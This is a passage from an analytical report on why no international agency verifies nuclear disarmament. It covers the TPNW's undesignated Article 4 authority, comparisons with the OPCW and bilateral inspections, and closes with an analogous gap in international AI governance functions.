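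Inspectors would need different skills depending on whether a state destroys its weapons before or after joining the treaty. If it destroys them first, inspectors would have to reconstruct the history of its program, as the IAEA did in South Africa. If it joins first, they would have to authenticate and track real warheads. A government worried about secrecy would probably destroy its weapons first, because it could then avoid negotiating a plan and having foreigners watch. But it would have to use whatever evidence it had kept to persuade the authority that the weapons were gone.

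The authority's mandate covers only states that have or had nuclear weapons of their own, not states that host another country's, as several NATO members do. A host that joins the treaty must have the weapons removed and then declare their removal to the UN Secretary-General. Designating an authority would still leave nobody to check that declaration.

### Why the negotiators named nobody

Article 4 requires the parties to designate "a competent international authority or authorities" but gives no date. The drafters evidently foresaw that a state with weapons, or one that had recently destroyed them, might join before an authority was designated. In that case, the Secretary-General must call an extraordinary meeting of the parties to take whatever decisions are needed.

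The same article gives the IAEA the safeguards work, so the negotiators had not overlooked the agency. The first draft, from May 2017, would also have had it verify the nuclear inventories of states that disarmed before joining. The final text gave the job of verifying elimination to the unnamed authority instead.

The parties gave their explanation in the Vienna Action Plan, their 2022 programme of work. It says the negotiators knew that carrying out Article 4 would be "a substantial endeavour" that needed a considered approach. The circumstances of the 2017 negotiations explain more. The nuclear-armed states stayed away, so no delegate could say what access to a warhead plant such a government would accept. A single inspection system would also have had to suit arsenals as different as those of North Korea and the United States. Leaving the authority open allowed delegates to finish the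 treaty in about four weeks of meetings.

However, negotiators can name a verifier in advance. The Pelindaba Treaty names the IAEA to verify nuclear disarmament in Africa. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor overlooks this when it calls the TPNW the only binding multilateral treaty that requires such verification. But the Pelindaba negotiators had an easier task, because Africa had only ever had one nuclear arsenal and the IAEA had already investigated its elimination.

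Money was another obstacle to creating an inspectorate at once. Under Article 9, a disarming state should pay for the verification of its own disarmament, while all parties share the cost of meetings. In 2017 there was no disarming state to pay, so the parties would have had to fund an inspectorate themselves. Most of them are small or developing countries, and the inspectors would have had nothing to inspect yet.

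### A state with 200 warheads

Suppose a state with 200 warheads ratifies the treaty on 1 January 2030. The treaty takes effect for it 90 days later. The parties normally meet every two years, so assume their next regular meeting opens on 1 November 2031. In the table, the ten years that the parties allow for destruction start on the day the treaty takes effect for the state.

| Date | What the state must do | What the authority would have to do |
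|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2030 | Take all 200 warheads out of operational status immediately | Check that it has done so, though Article 4 does not expressly assign this task |
| 1 May 2030 | Declare that it owns nuclear weapons | Nothing |
| 31 May 2030 | Submit a plan for eliminating its programme | Receive the plan, unless the state sends it to the parties |
| To November 2031 | Negotiate the plan | Negotiate the plan and submit it to the parties' meeting |
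| By 1 April 2040 | Destroy the warheads; eliminate or convert the facilities | Verify both, and keep track of the nuclear material |
| On completing the plan | Have begun safeguards talks with the IAEA | Confirm that the state has carried out the plan |
| By 1 October 2041 | Bring the safeguards agreement into force, then make a final declaration | Hand over to the IAEA |

The lack of a designated authority would matter from the day a nuclear-armed state joined the treaty, when it would have to remove its weapons from operational status. The treaty does not define "operational status", so the state might remove warheads from their missiles or merely cancel the crews' launch orders. Without inspectors, other governments would have to use satellites and their own intelligence to judge what had changed, and few of the treaty's parties have much of either.

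The declaration due in May 2030 does not help much, because it only has to state whether the country owns nuclear weapons, not how many. The figure of 200 would first appear in the plan, if at all. Before accepting the plan, the authority would have to decide what evidence the state must provide to show that it did not have 210. It would have to decide this early because production records and staff are easier to find at the start of the process than ten years later.

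If the parties have still not designated an authority by 31 May, the state can meet its deadline by sending the plan to them instead. But the state must then negotiate the plan with the authority, and the article provides no substitute. The Secretary-General's extraordinary meeting would have to find one quickly, or the state would miss the November 2031 meeting through no fault of its own. The state would still have a duty to destroy the weapons as soon as possible. It might do so before any inspector arrived, which would also destroy the best evidence.

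The required pace also depends on when the ten-year period starts, which the parties' 2022 decision does not specify. If the period includes the 19 months of negotiation, as the table assumes, the state would have eight years and five months for destruction and would need to destroy about 24 warheads a year. If the period instead began when the parties approved the plan, the deadline would be November 2041 and the state would need to destroy only 20 a year. Neither rate is demanding for an established weapon plant. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, working with the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that the United States dismantled 184 warheads in 2022 and Russia about 100. At the American rate, dismantling 200 warheads would take about 13 months, so converting the facilities and satisfying the inspectors would probably take longer than dismantling the warheads.

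The nuclear material would need monitoring for most of the decade. A join-and-destroy state is exempt from the treaty's general duty to accept comprehensive safeguards, and it need not start talks with the IAEA until it completes the plan. If the state began dismantling in early 2032, the first plutonium might sit in storage for more than nine years before those safeguards covered it. If each warhead held 4 kilograms, the stock would grow to 800 kilograms. The authority would have to seal and monitor it, or arrange for the IAEA to start early, because otherwise the state could turn it back into weapons.

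The state itself makes the final declaration that it has met its obligations, and it reports on its own progress to every meeting of the parties. Article 4 expressly requires the authority to report to the parties on destroy-and-join states, but it has no such requirement for join-and-destroy states. The negotiators could add one to the plan.

A state that encounters unexpected difficulties may ask for up to five more years, which in this example would move the destruction deadline to April 2045. It must explain the reasons and submit a revised plan. The parties then have to decide whether the technical problem is real or the government has changed its mind. Under the 2022 decision, they are to consult their scientific advisers and "relevant international technical agencies", but the decision does not mention the authority, whose inspectors would know the plant best. A state that had changed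 its mind could also withdraw from the treaty on 12 months' notice if it claimed that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests.

### The meetings from 2022 to 2025

The parties first met in Vienna in June 2022. Their agenda listed the deadlines for destruction and the competent international authority as separate items, and they settled the deadlines but postponed designating the authority. They gave states up to ten years to destroy their own weapons, with a possible extension, and gave host states 90 days to have foreign weapons removed.

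The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor suggests that ten years might be enough even for the United States or Russia to dismantle its warheads. The United States has about 5,000, including retired ones, and would need 27 years to dismantle them at its 2022 pace. To finish in ten, it would have to work nearly three times as fast. That may be possible with more staff and shifts, but inspectors would then have to keep up with some 500 warheads a year, far more than anyone has attempted in an exercise.

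The Vienna Action Plan records the parties' view that they need not designate an authority even by the time a nuclear-armed state joins the treaty. This is a fair reading of Article 4, which provides for an extraordinary meeting if none has been designated by then. The parties promised to work towards "a coherent approach" to the authority's mandate, to appoint national contact points within 90 days and to do their best to advance verification.

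The treaty's parties gave the work to an informal group on Article 4, chaired by Mexico and New Zealand. Any party can take part, and the chairs can invite outside experts and states that have signed but not ratified. The group can only make recommendations. It was expected to meet about once a month in 2023.

The parties also created a Scientific Advisory Group of up to 15 members, whom the president of the meeting appoints from the parties' nominations. The advisers are supposed to help with Article 4, but they also report on the state of nuclear arsenals, the risk of nuclear war and the effects of nuclear weapons on people. Their mandate includes building a wider network of scientists and institutions, which could eventually supply some of the people an inspectorate would need.

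Neither of the next two meetings designated an authority. The second, which ended in New York on 1 December 2023, elected Akan Rakhmetullin of Kazakhstan to preside over the third (United Nations, 2025). By the third meeting, in March 2025, Malaysia had replaced Mexico as one of the working group's two chairs. The group submitted another report, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the Third Meeting of States Parties*.

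### The first review conference

South Africa presided over the review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Its ambassador, Xolisa Mabhongo, said the parties would assess five years of progress, "identify gaps" and agree on practical priorities for the next cycle, according to Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026). The final document was meant to be an action plan for the next five years.

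VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that member states stressed the need to advance a mechanism for verifying nuclear disarmament. But Vietnam's priorities were to recruit more members, raise awareness of the harm done by nuclear weapons and strengthen cooperation among the treaty's supporters. Its ambassador, Do Hung Viet, had presided over the failed NPT conference in May and knew how little the nuclear-weapon states were offering.

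The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of non-governmental organizations, wrote in *TPNW First Review Conference* that the parties would examine how they had carried out the Vienna Action Plan, which includes the promises on the authority. ICAN's updates from New York between 2 December and the morning of 4 December, the conference's last day, mention no decision on Article 4.

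Some supporters of the treaty were more concerned about pressure on nuclear-armed states than about verification. In the Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement to the conference, Libby Flatoff said the TPNW had "not put adequate pressure" on the nuclear-weapon states and was not a sufficient response to nuclear dangers on its own. She asked the treaty's parties to press the United States, Russia and China to freeze their forces and hold serious talks on reductions. She wanted any elimination to be verifiable, but her recommendations did not include designating the authority. These priorities make sense if the main problem is that no nuclear-armed state intends to disarm.

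### Who could do the job

The IAEA is the obvious candidate. It has inspectors and laboratories, it has investigated one former arsenal, and it must conclude a safeguards agreement with the disarming state in any case. Giving it the whole task would avoid a handover of seals and records between two bodies.

The IAEA's statute lets it apply safeguards when states ask, but the TPNW's parties cannot order it to verify disarmament. Its Board of Governors would have to approve, and the five nuclear-weapon states, which all reject the treaty, normally sit on the board. None of them has a veto, but together with their allies they could make approval difficult. The IAEA would also need more expertise. If a state destroyed its weapons before joining the treaty, the work would be familiar, and the agency would mainly need to add a few weapon specialists. If a state joined before destroying them, the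 agency would have to handle classified objects with a staff drawn largely from countries that are not allowed to learn what is inside them.

A new agency would answer to the ban treaty's parties, much as the chemical weapons agency answers to the parties of its own treaty. It could design its rules for warheads from the start instead of adapting methods designed for civil nuclear material. But its founders would all be states without nuclear weapons, so they would have to recruit weapon specialists from countries that oppose the treaty or depend on the disarming state's own specialists. The agency might also wait decades for its first inspection, and until then its inspectors could learn only from exercises.

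The treaty refers to an "authority or authorities", so the parties could instead divide the work. The IAEA could take custody of the plutonium and uranium, and another body could deal with warheads and weapon plants. This division suits the physical process, in which a secret warhead eventually becomes metal that is no longer secret. It would be weakest when material passes from one body to the other. If a container arrived with a broken seal, each body could blame the other, so the parties would need to know in advance which was responsible.

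Finally, the parties could form a separate authority for each case, since the same team could hardly serve both Britain and Pakistan, for example. If Britain joined, American specialists might confirm that its warheads were genuine, since the two countries already share classified weapon information, while inspectors from other countries tracked the containers. If Pakistan joined, India would most need convincing, but Pakistan would least want to admit Indian inspectors.

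A drawback of this flexibility is that the disarming state would already be a party by the time the extraordinary meeting took place, so it would have a say in who inspected it. It could hold out for lenient inspectors, and the other parties might give way for fear of losing the first nuclear-armed state to join.

Dividing the work looks like the most practical of these options. The IAEA would be responsible for nuclear material in every case, and a team assembled for each state would be responsible for its warheads. The parties could approach the IAEA about its part now, because accounting for nuclear material varies much less between countries than the secrecy rules at weapon plants do. They would still have to wait for a real case before choosing the warhead specialists.

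### Can inspectors rely on cooperation?

In a 2022 volume that Pavel Podvig edited for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), he and his co-authors argue that inspections under the ban treaty need not resemble those of earlier treaties. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's account, they think past practice grew out of distrust between rivals and a determination to protect weapon secrets. In their view, a state that gave up its arsenal and joined the treaty would have undergone a deep and visible political change, and it would seek out inspectors to show that the change was real.

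A government that had renounced nuclear weapons for good would have less reason to hide how its military once stored or planned to use them. It could help inspectors search for hidden warheads by opening archives, letting former staff speak freely and inviting inspectors to places they had not asked to see. Inspectors would still need information barriers, because the NPT's limits on sharing weapon designs would still apply.

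South Africa under F. W. de Klerk fits the argument well, but one case is weak evidence for a prediction about nine very different states. A government might also join under economic or military pressure, without changing its view of nuclear weapons. A plan that runs for ten to fifteen years could easily outlast the government that agreed to it, and inspectors who had relied on that government's goodwill would be in a weak position when a less friendly one took office.

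Friendly hosts can also give inspectors false confidence, as Britain and Norway warned after their exercises, and the disarming state's neighbours may not be friendly with it. If the authority told India that Pakistan had been open and helpful, India would still ask how many warheads the inspectors had counted. Cooperation can make inspections much easier, but the authority would also need physical evidence and records that convince governments outside the process.

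The UNIDIR volume calls for "building capacity", rather than simply waiting for a cooperative state, and for a critical mass of institutions to support a world that does not depend on nuclear weapons. *Fit for Purpose* (2019), an article by Tamara Patton, Sébastien Philippe and Zia Mian on implementing the TPNW, had proposed a similar evolutionary strategy, in which the parties develop the treaty's institutions as its membership and tasks grow. The Scientific Advisory Group, which began with a broad mandate and no inspections to run, fits this approach. The risk is that gradual growth depends on new tasks, and the treaty will produce very few if no nuclear-armed state joins.

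### Is a ban without a verifier empty?

Nuclear-armed states and NATO describe the TPNW as a call for "unilateral" and "unverifiable" disarmament. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor calls both descriptions misleading, because nothing in the treaty prevents several nuclear-armed states from agreeing to disarm together and joining on that basis, and verification is compulsory for each of them. The Monitor adds that the parties cannot design everything now, since they will have to tailor any general model to the state that joins. It expects them to designate the authority only after making substantial progress on the model.

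The treaty requires disarmament to be verified, so the critics' stronger objection would be that nobody could carry out the verification today. A government considering joining cannot find out who would enter its plants, what they would be allowed to measure or how they would protect its secrets. It would have to commit first and negotiate these things afterwards.

There is little sign that this uncertainty keeps nuclear-armed states out of the treaty. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor reports that they say the security environment does not favour further reductions. Most are modernizing their arsenals, and some are enlarging them. A fully staffed authority would not remove these reasons for staying out. The lack of an authority has no practical effect on the current parties, because the IAEA already safeguards their nuclear activities and the treaty's prohibitions apply to them regardless.

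Waiting to designate an authority would do the most harm if a nuclear-armed state decided to join. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, the parties will probably need many years to adopt an approach to verification. But they would have only 150 days between the state's ratification and the deadline for its disarmament plan, because the treaty takes effect for a state 90 days after it ratifies and the plan is due 60 days later. A government might give them more time by announcing its intention earlier, but South Africa announced its disarmament only after completing it. And if a reforming government offered to disarm but had to wait two years for an authority to negotiate with, its successor might withdraw the offer.

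Waiting therefore makes sense for the plan itself, which depends on the state's warheads, buildings and secrecy laws, but much less sense for decisions that do not depend on them. The parties could decide now who negotiates if a state joins next year, how that body reports, who advances the money before the disarming state pays, and when the ten-year period begins. They could also list qualified inspectors and ask the IAEA on what terms it would help. The UN's new group of verification experts may give them useful technical advice in 2029, but none of these steps requires it. Nor do they require the consent of a nuclear-armed state, except that the IAEA's board would have to approve the agency's part.

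## What the cases share and why no agency was created

Any explanation for why no agency was created has to cover the cases in which nuclear-armed states took part, as well as the ban treaty, which has no nuclear-armed member to inspect. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union were both drafting plans for an international inspectorate, and by 2002 the United States and Russia had a nearly complete draft agreement for IAEA monitoring of their weapon plutonium.

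| Case | Who inspected | Mandate | What they checked | Real warheads? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Disarmament Organization, 1961–62 | Nobody | Two draft treaties | Nothing | No | Lapsed with the plan for general disarmament |
| INF, START I and New START, 1988–2020 | American and Russian officers, in each other's country | Bilateral treaties | Missiles, launchers and bombers; later also warheads on missiles | Yes, but covered, and only to count them | New START expired in February 2026 |
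| Megatons to Megawatts, 1993–2013 | American and Russian monitors | Bilateral purchase agreement | Dilution and use of weapon-grade uranium | No | Completed |
| South Africa, from 1991 | IAEA | Safeguards agreement and an invitation | Uranium, records, workshops and test shafts | No, already dismantled | IAEA found the evidence consistent with South Africa's account |
| Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002 | Nobody | Feasibility study with the IAEA | Nothing beyond equipment tests | No | Neither country signed the draft agreement |
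| British exercises with Norway, the United States and Sweden, 2007–2017 | Teams from partner governments | Invitations | Simulated dismantlement, storage and transport | No, though one mock-up contained fissile material | No treaty has used the methods |
| IPNDV and UN expert groups, since 2014 | Nobody, outside exercises | Research and discussion only | Simulated dismantlement and declarations | No | IPNDV continues; the GSTE first meets in 2027 |
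| Ban treaty authority, since 2017 | Nobody | Article 4 of the treaty | Nothing | No | Still undesignated in late November 2026 |

In none of these cases did an international inspector examine an intact warhead.

### The agency for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans an entire class of weapons and has its own agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Members must declare and destroy their stockpiles, and OPCW inspectors verify the destruction. As Mayhew and colleagues explain, the agency also visits declared chemical facilities, investigates reported use of chemical weapons, and can make challenge inspections at other sites suspected of producing them.

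On 7 July 2023, OPCW (2023) confirmed that its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, a total of 72,304 tonnes. The last was an American rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, which workers in Kentucky drained and burned. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* puts the declared Russian stockpile at about 40,000 tonnes and the American one at nearly 30,000, so two countries had owned almost all of the total. OPCW (2024) reports that members destroyed only 358 tonnes in 2023, half a per cent of the total.

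The OPCW's record also includes serious failures. The United States finished destroying its chemical weapons only after several deadline extensions, according to Nayan's *The Chemical Disarmament and the United States* (2023). Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the convention. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) reports that Syria, which is a member, lost some of its rights under the convention for using chemical weapons and failing to comply with inspections. The OPCW and many governments have accused both Russia and Syria of keeping secret stocks, according to the Arms Control Association. The agency verified the destruction of all the stocks that governments declared, which is a weaker achievement than finding all the stocks they had.

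Several features of chemical weapons made even this possible. The convention bans them completely, so inspectors did not have to protect the secrets of an arsenal its owner meant to keep. For this reason, Mayhew and colleagues think complete elimination may be easier to verify than a limit. Chemists have known how to make sarin for decades, so an inspector who samples a shell learns little that could help another country build one. No rule like Article I of the NPT treats inspectors differently depending on whether their own state has the weapons.

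The owners of chemical weapons had also lost interest in them. In its 2023 announcement, the United States called its stockpile "obsolete". According to ScienceAlert, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev had agreed more than thirty years earlier to stop production and destroy their stocks, so the two largest owners had agreed to give up the weapons before the convention existed. The OPCW also inspects the civil chemical industry, so it still has work after the last declared weapons are destroyed.

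### No treaty to verify

One explanation for the lack of a nuclear disarmament agency is that an agency needs an agreement to verify, and no multilateral treaty has ever reduced a nuclear arsenal. The proposed International Disarmament Organization was abandoned along with the treaty that would have created it. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states to negotiate but leaves verification to whatever agreement they reach. The OPCW is consistent with this explanation, because the Chemical Weapons Convention both required states to destroy their stockpiles and created the agency to verify that they did.

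The Biological Weapons Convention is a strong counterexample because it is a multilateral ban on a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate. It relies on its members' commitments and on information they share voluntarily. Britain was one of the main supporters of a protocol that would have added inspections, according to Plant, but governments abandoned the negotiations. The United States and Russia could have used the IAEA without a multilateral treaty, since its statute allows it to serve bilateral arrangements, but they signed several missile treaties and gave the agency no role in any of them.

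The explanation also does not account for why there was no treaty. Sometimes the reason is disagreement over inspections. Around 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. Their 1963 treaty banned tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could detect them from outside the other's territory.

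### Weapon secrets

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspection itself is usually the obstacle. They model a bargain between a state that might secretly arm and a rival that watches it. In each period, a secret effort to arm succeeds with probability λ. If it has not succeeded, the rival detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the state will keep an agreement that relies on the rival's own intelligence if

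[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here S is the value that the agreement creates by avoiding an arms race or war, G is the gain from arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the chance of exposure multiplied by the reward the state would lose. (Success counts as exposure because the model assumes that a newly armed state shows its strength.)

Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. The temptation to cheat is 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 3. If satellites and spies would detect an unfinished effort one time in ten, the expected loss is 0.19 × 10 = 1.9, so the state cheats. If better monitoring raised detection to one time in two, the expected loss would be 0.55 × 10 = 5.5, so the state would comply.

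But inspectors who improve detection also learn other things, such as where a base is vulnerable. A state will not let them in if this knowledge would give its rival a military advantage so large that the rival might break the agreement to exploit it. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. It helps explain why the superpowers' treaties covered missiles, which satellites could count, but not stored warheads.

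The INF negotiations show how much the design of inspections matters. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two sides later agreed on narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders had also concluded that their generals were more worried about exposing incompetence than about losing military strength.

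Secrecy therefore explains much of the pattern, but the NPT's rules explain less. The articles against sharing weapon designs were no obstacle to inspections between the United States and Russia, yet the two countries never agreed to verify each other's warhead dismantlement. A state can also avoid revealing its designs by melting down its weapon cores before inspection, as South Africa did. Weapons facilities can also admit some kinds of inspectors. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment got its first real experience of verification from a practice challenge inspection for chemical weapons, according to Plant.

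In principle, an international agency could remove the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether the state had complied. Coe and Vaynman doubt that rivals would trust an agency to do this. In Iraq, the CIA penetrated the UN inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. So Saddam Hussein had good reason to keep inspectors out of his palaces even when he had no weapons there. Coe and Vaynman think that the United States took this resistance as a sign of hidden weapons, and that this contributed to the 2003 war.

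To reduce the risk of leaks, the IAEA has so far passed sensitive weapon information only to inspectors from the five nuclear-weapon states, according to *Fit for Purpose* (Patton, Philippe and Mian, 2019). This protects weapon designs, but every other country has to rely on nationals of the states whose promises it wants checked.

### Inspection between equals

The strongest states may accept inspectors only from countries they can inspect in return. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) covers 99 inspection arrangements in 31 arms control agreements. In bilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 arrangements. In multilateral agreements, they did so in 53 per cent of arrangements, while a body created by the treaty inspected in 26 per cent and an existing outside body in 21 per cent. The figures come from a short research sprint, so they are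 better evidence of a broad pattern than of exact shares.

The history of one-sided inspection supports the same conclusion. The Allies inspected a defeated Germany after the First World War under the Treaty of Versailles, and the UN inspected a defeated Iraq in the 1990s. But in the early 1930s, when general disarmament would have brought inspectors to Britain as well, the British government resisted. It feared that inspectors would discover how small its stocks of war material were, and that France would then stop believing Britain could protect it from Germany. A state with weaknesses to hide may therefore resist inspection even when it is reciprocal.

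But a simpler account fits the bilateral cases. In *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, Dai (2002) argues that governments want good monitoring when a violation would hurt them directly, as secret arming does. If the violation is also hard to see, they must either watch one another or pay an organization to do it, and using an organization becomes more efficient as the number of parties grows. Two countries therefore have little to gain from an intermediary, regardless of how proud or powerful they are.

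The chemical weapons case counts against a strict version of the explanation. The United States and Russia both admitted international inspectors to sites where they destroyed weapons, and neither insisted on sending only its own. But the convention placed the same duties on every member with a stockpile, so each had some assurance that the other was giving up as much. The evidence supports a milder claim, that strong states want their rivals to carry the same burden, even if an agency does the inspecting. The NPT's one-sided safeguards cannot provide that equal burden.

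Chennery and colleagues also found that institutions carried out nine of the 13 arrangements for challenge inspections, but only 21 per cent of all arrangements. An accusation of cheating may be easier to pursue, and for others to believe, when it does not depend entirely on the accuser's own inspectors.

### Unready techniques

Authenticating warheads and finding hidden ones remain unsolved problems. Patton and colleagues add that the IAEA has no systematic procedures for military sites. Reconstructing decades of plutonium and uranium production in a large weapon programme would also leave much larger uncertainties than it did in South Africa. They recommend developing "nuclear archaeology", methods for independently working out how much weapon material a state has produced.

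These gaps would limit what an agency could conclude today, but they do not explain why none exists. In 1962 both superpowers were willing to design an inspectorate before anyone knew how it would verify that warheads had been eliminated. The two governments later dropped the Trilateral Initiative even though work on its measuring equipment was well advanced. An agency could also have started with easier work. American and Russian monitors followed 500 tonnes of uranium through dilution, and nothing technical prevented the IAEA from taking part.

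The OPCW shows that governments will set up an agency despite an unsolved technical problem. It can verify that a declared shell has gone into an incinerator, but it cannot be sure that a country has declared every shell.

### The cost of waiting

Cost has influenced how governments verify agreements. Mayhew and colleagues say it was the main reason the United States and Russia replaced START I's inspections with New START's less demanding ones, and that it helps keep regular chemical inspections to about three every ten years. The United States also cited expense when it voted against the GSTE, and the ban treaty's members could hardly afford an idle inspectorate.

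But these sums are small compared with military spending. Coe and Vaynman put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 270,000 times the unofficial estimate of $10 million a year for inspections under the Trilateral Initiative. They suspect that monitoring rarely costs enough to prevent an agreement. Dai adds that when many states each hope that others will pay, a few rich ones may pay for everything if they want the information badly enough. Both superpowers could have paid for monitoring at any time.

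The risk that an agency would sit idle is a better explanation for why none was created than its cost. The IAEA always has reactors to visit and the OPCW always has chemical plants, but a body concerned only with warheads might lose its best people between cases. Still, governments have paid to operate most of the test-ban treaty's monitoring system, even though the treaty has never entered into force. They could reduce the problem of idle periods by attaching a small warhead unit to an agency that already has other work, which is one of the options open to parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

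### What the explanations leave

Together, the lack of a treaty and the trade-off between transparency and security explain most of the record. An inspectorate could not inspect an arsenal without its owner's consent, and owners would not accept inspections that exposed more than they gained. When the United States and Russia did agree to inspections, they did without an agency because only two parties were involved. Cost and unready inspection techniques would affect how well an agency worked more than whether governments created one.

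The end of the Trilateral Initiative is harder to fit into this pattern, since its equipment was designed to protect secrets. Uppsala University (2026) concludes that the most durable verification systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it, which may help explain the initiative's end. Cheating with stored plutonium would have been hard to discover by other means, but the plutonium was surplus, so neither government had much to fear if the other kept its own out of the initiative.

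### Agency first or treaty first?

Governments that want a treaty first can argue that nobody can design inspections without knowing what a state has promised. The UN Atomic Energy Commission tried in 1946, when the General Assembly asked it to propose safeguards before the great powers had agreed on any limits. The commission's members argued about where inspectors could go and what they could measure until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The commission then stopped working, and the UN dissolved it in 1952. Participants in the workshop that Mayhew and colleagues describe preferred to start with a narrow agreement and extend it. The INF, START and chemical weapons treaties had all built on earlier agreements.

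Patton and colleagues argue for building part of the institution early. They proposed that the ban treaty's members set up a small support unit and a scientific advisory board, which could later grow into a standing organization that assembles inspectors as needed. The advisers would look for verification problems and solutions before a nuclear-armed state joined, and the unit would build relations with the IAEA and other bodies. The members have since created a scientific advisory group, but it has no inspectors to call on.

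Both sides can claim the IAEA as a precedent, because the agency existed before the NPT but wrote its detailed procedures for the treaty's safeguards afterwards. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, thirteen years before the treaty took effect, so the treaty's drafters could give the safeguards work to an agency that already had inspectors. The agency's board began drawing up the rules for the new safeguards in April 1970, a month after the treaty took effect, and finished in March 1971.

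An agency built before its treaty may be stuck with a mandate, a board and voting rules that suited an earlier purpose. The IAEA, which predates the NPT, handles only part of that treaty and leaves the rest, including disarmament, to the review conferences. The OPCW and the test-ban organization have authority over the whole of the treaties that created them, and Mayhew and colleagues think this newer arrangement makes an agency more effective. Patton and colleagues similarly criticize the influence of the nuclear-weapon states at the IAEA.

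It is much less certain that having an agency in place would make states more willing to disarm, because an agency for warheads would not give a government a reason to reduce its arsenal. The test-ban organization has run a worldwide monitoring network for years, but not enough of the necessary governments have ratified the treaty. Dai warns against copying the strong inspectorates of the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention into areas where states have different incentives.

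Verification could still help a government that already had a reason to disarm. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that adversaries often conclude agreements with intrusive inspections when political upheaval makes them less sure of each other. A government that is certain its rival will cheat will not sign an agreement. If a new leader or a crisis makes it less certain, an agreement becomes worth the risk, but only with strong monitoring. Reagan's advisers were still arguing over the level of verification for the INF Treaty on 10 September 1987, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed it on 8 December. South Africa's opening in the early 1990s also resulted from political change.

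If such opportunities are brief, states should do some of the preparation before one arrives. The evidence favours having staff, records, candidate inspectors and draft procedures ready, while leaving the rules for each arsenal to the treaty. It does not support the idea that a fully equipped agency would bring about a treaty.

### When the bilateral inspections stopped

The lack of an international agency arguably did little harm for about thirty years. The two countries with most of the world's warheads inspected each other, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits their treaties with making the competition more stable and predictable. An international inspectorate would have repeated much of their inspection work with less experienced people.

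The argument that bilateral treaties made an international agency unnecessary was always stronger for stability than for disarmament. American and Russian inspectors did not follow any warhead to dismantlement, and they had no role in the other seven arsenals. The treaties made it easier to accept the lack of international verification of disarmament, but they were not a substitute for that verification.

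Since New START expired in February 2026, an agency would no longer duplicate anything. This strengthens the case for one, but creating it is no easier, because the United States and Russia would have to admit its inspectors to the sites they have closed to each other. Delay could also make it harder to train the agency's staff. It would need the people who negotiated and ran past inspections as trainers, and Mayhew and colleagues warn that they are not passing on their experience to a new generation.

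The two governments may also come to miss the inspections, because undetected cheating is now easier. That is closer to the conditions in which durable inspections began, according to Uppsala University. But if Washington, Moscow and Beijing agreed on new limits, by Dai's reasoning they might again decide to manage without an agency. The efficiency case for an agency would be much clearer if all nine nuclear-armed states took part.

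## AI governance functions that no international body holds

Governments assigned the IAEA to check non-nuclear-weapon states, but they assigned no agency to check that nuclear-armed states disarm. Something similar could happen with artificial intelligence (AI). If governments divide the work among specialised bodies, each may receive only the tasks that the most powerful states can tolerate, and none may receive the task that would constrain those states most. This warning is inferred from the disarmament cases, not from evidence about AI.

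Writers on AI have raised narrower versions of the problem. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no institution in Washington is clearly responsible for evaluating AI models or for decisions about their release. In Beijing, many ministries and agencies have an interest in the subject, but none is clearly empowered to assess the risks of "frontier" models, the most capable ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, given that one of the executives proposing rules runs the company now winning the race.

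### Six functions and their holders

Proposals for governing AI commonly include scientific assessment, technical standards, model evaluation, incident reporting, verification of limits, and enforcement. The table shows who held each function internationally in late 2026.

| Function | Who holds it | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Publish findings for governments |
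| Technical standards | International standards bodies such as ISO and IEC | Publish standards, which are voluntary unless a law requires them |
| Model evaluation | No worldwide body; national AI institutes cooperate in a network, and the EU's AI Office covers the EU market | Compare methods; test models where national or EU law, or the developer, allows it |
| Incident reporting | No worldwide body; a US-China channel and, for the EU market, the AI Office | Warn the other government; receive developers' reports |
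| Verification of limits on training or development | None | |
| Enforcement | None worldwide; the AI Office for the EU market | Demand information and impose fines under EU law |

Of the international bodies working on AI governance, the United Nations has the widest membership but the most limited role. In summer 2026 it brought all 193 member states to Geneva for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew on the scientific panel's first report, according to Brookings (2026). The panel can summarize research on AI risks for governments, but it cannot inspect companies to gather more information.

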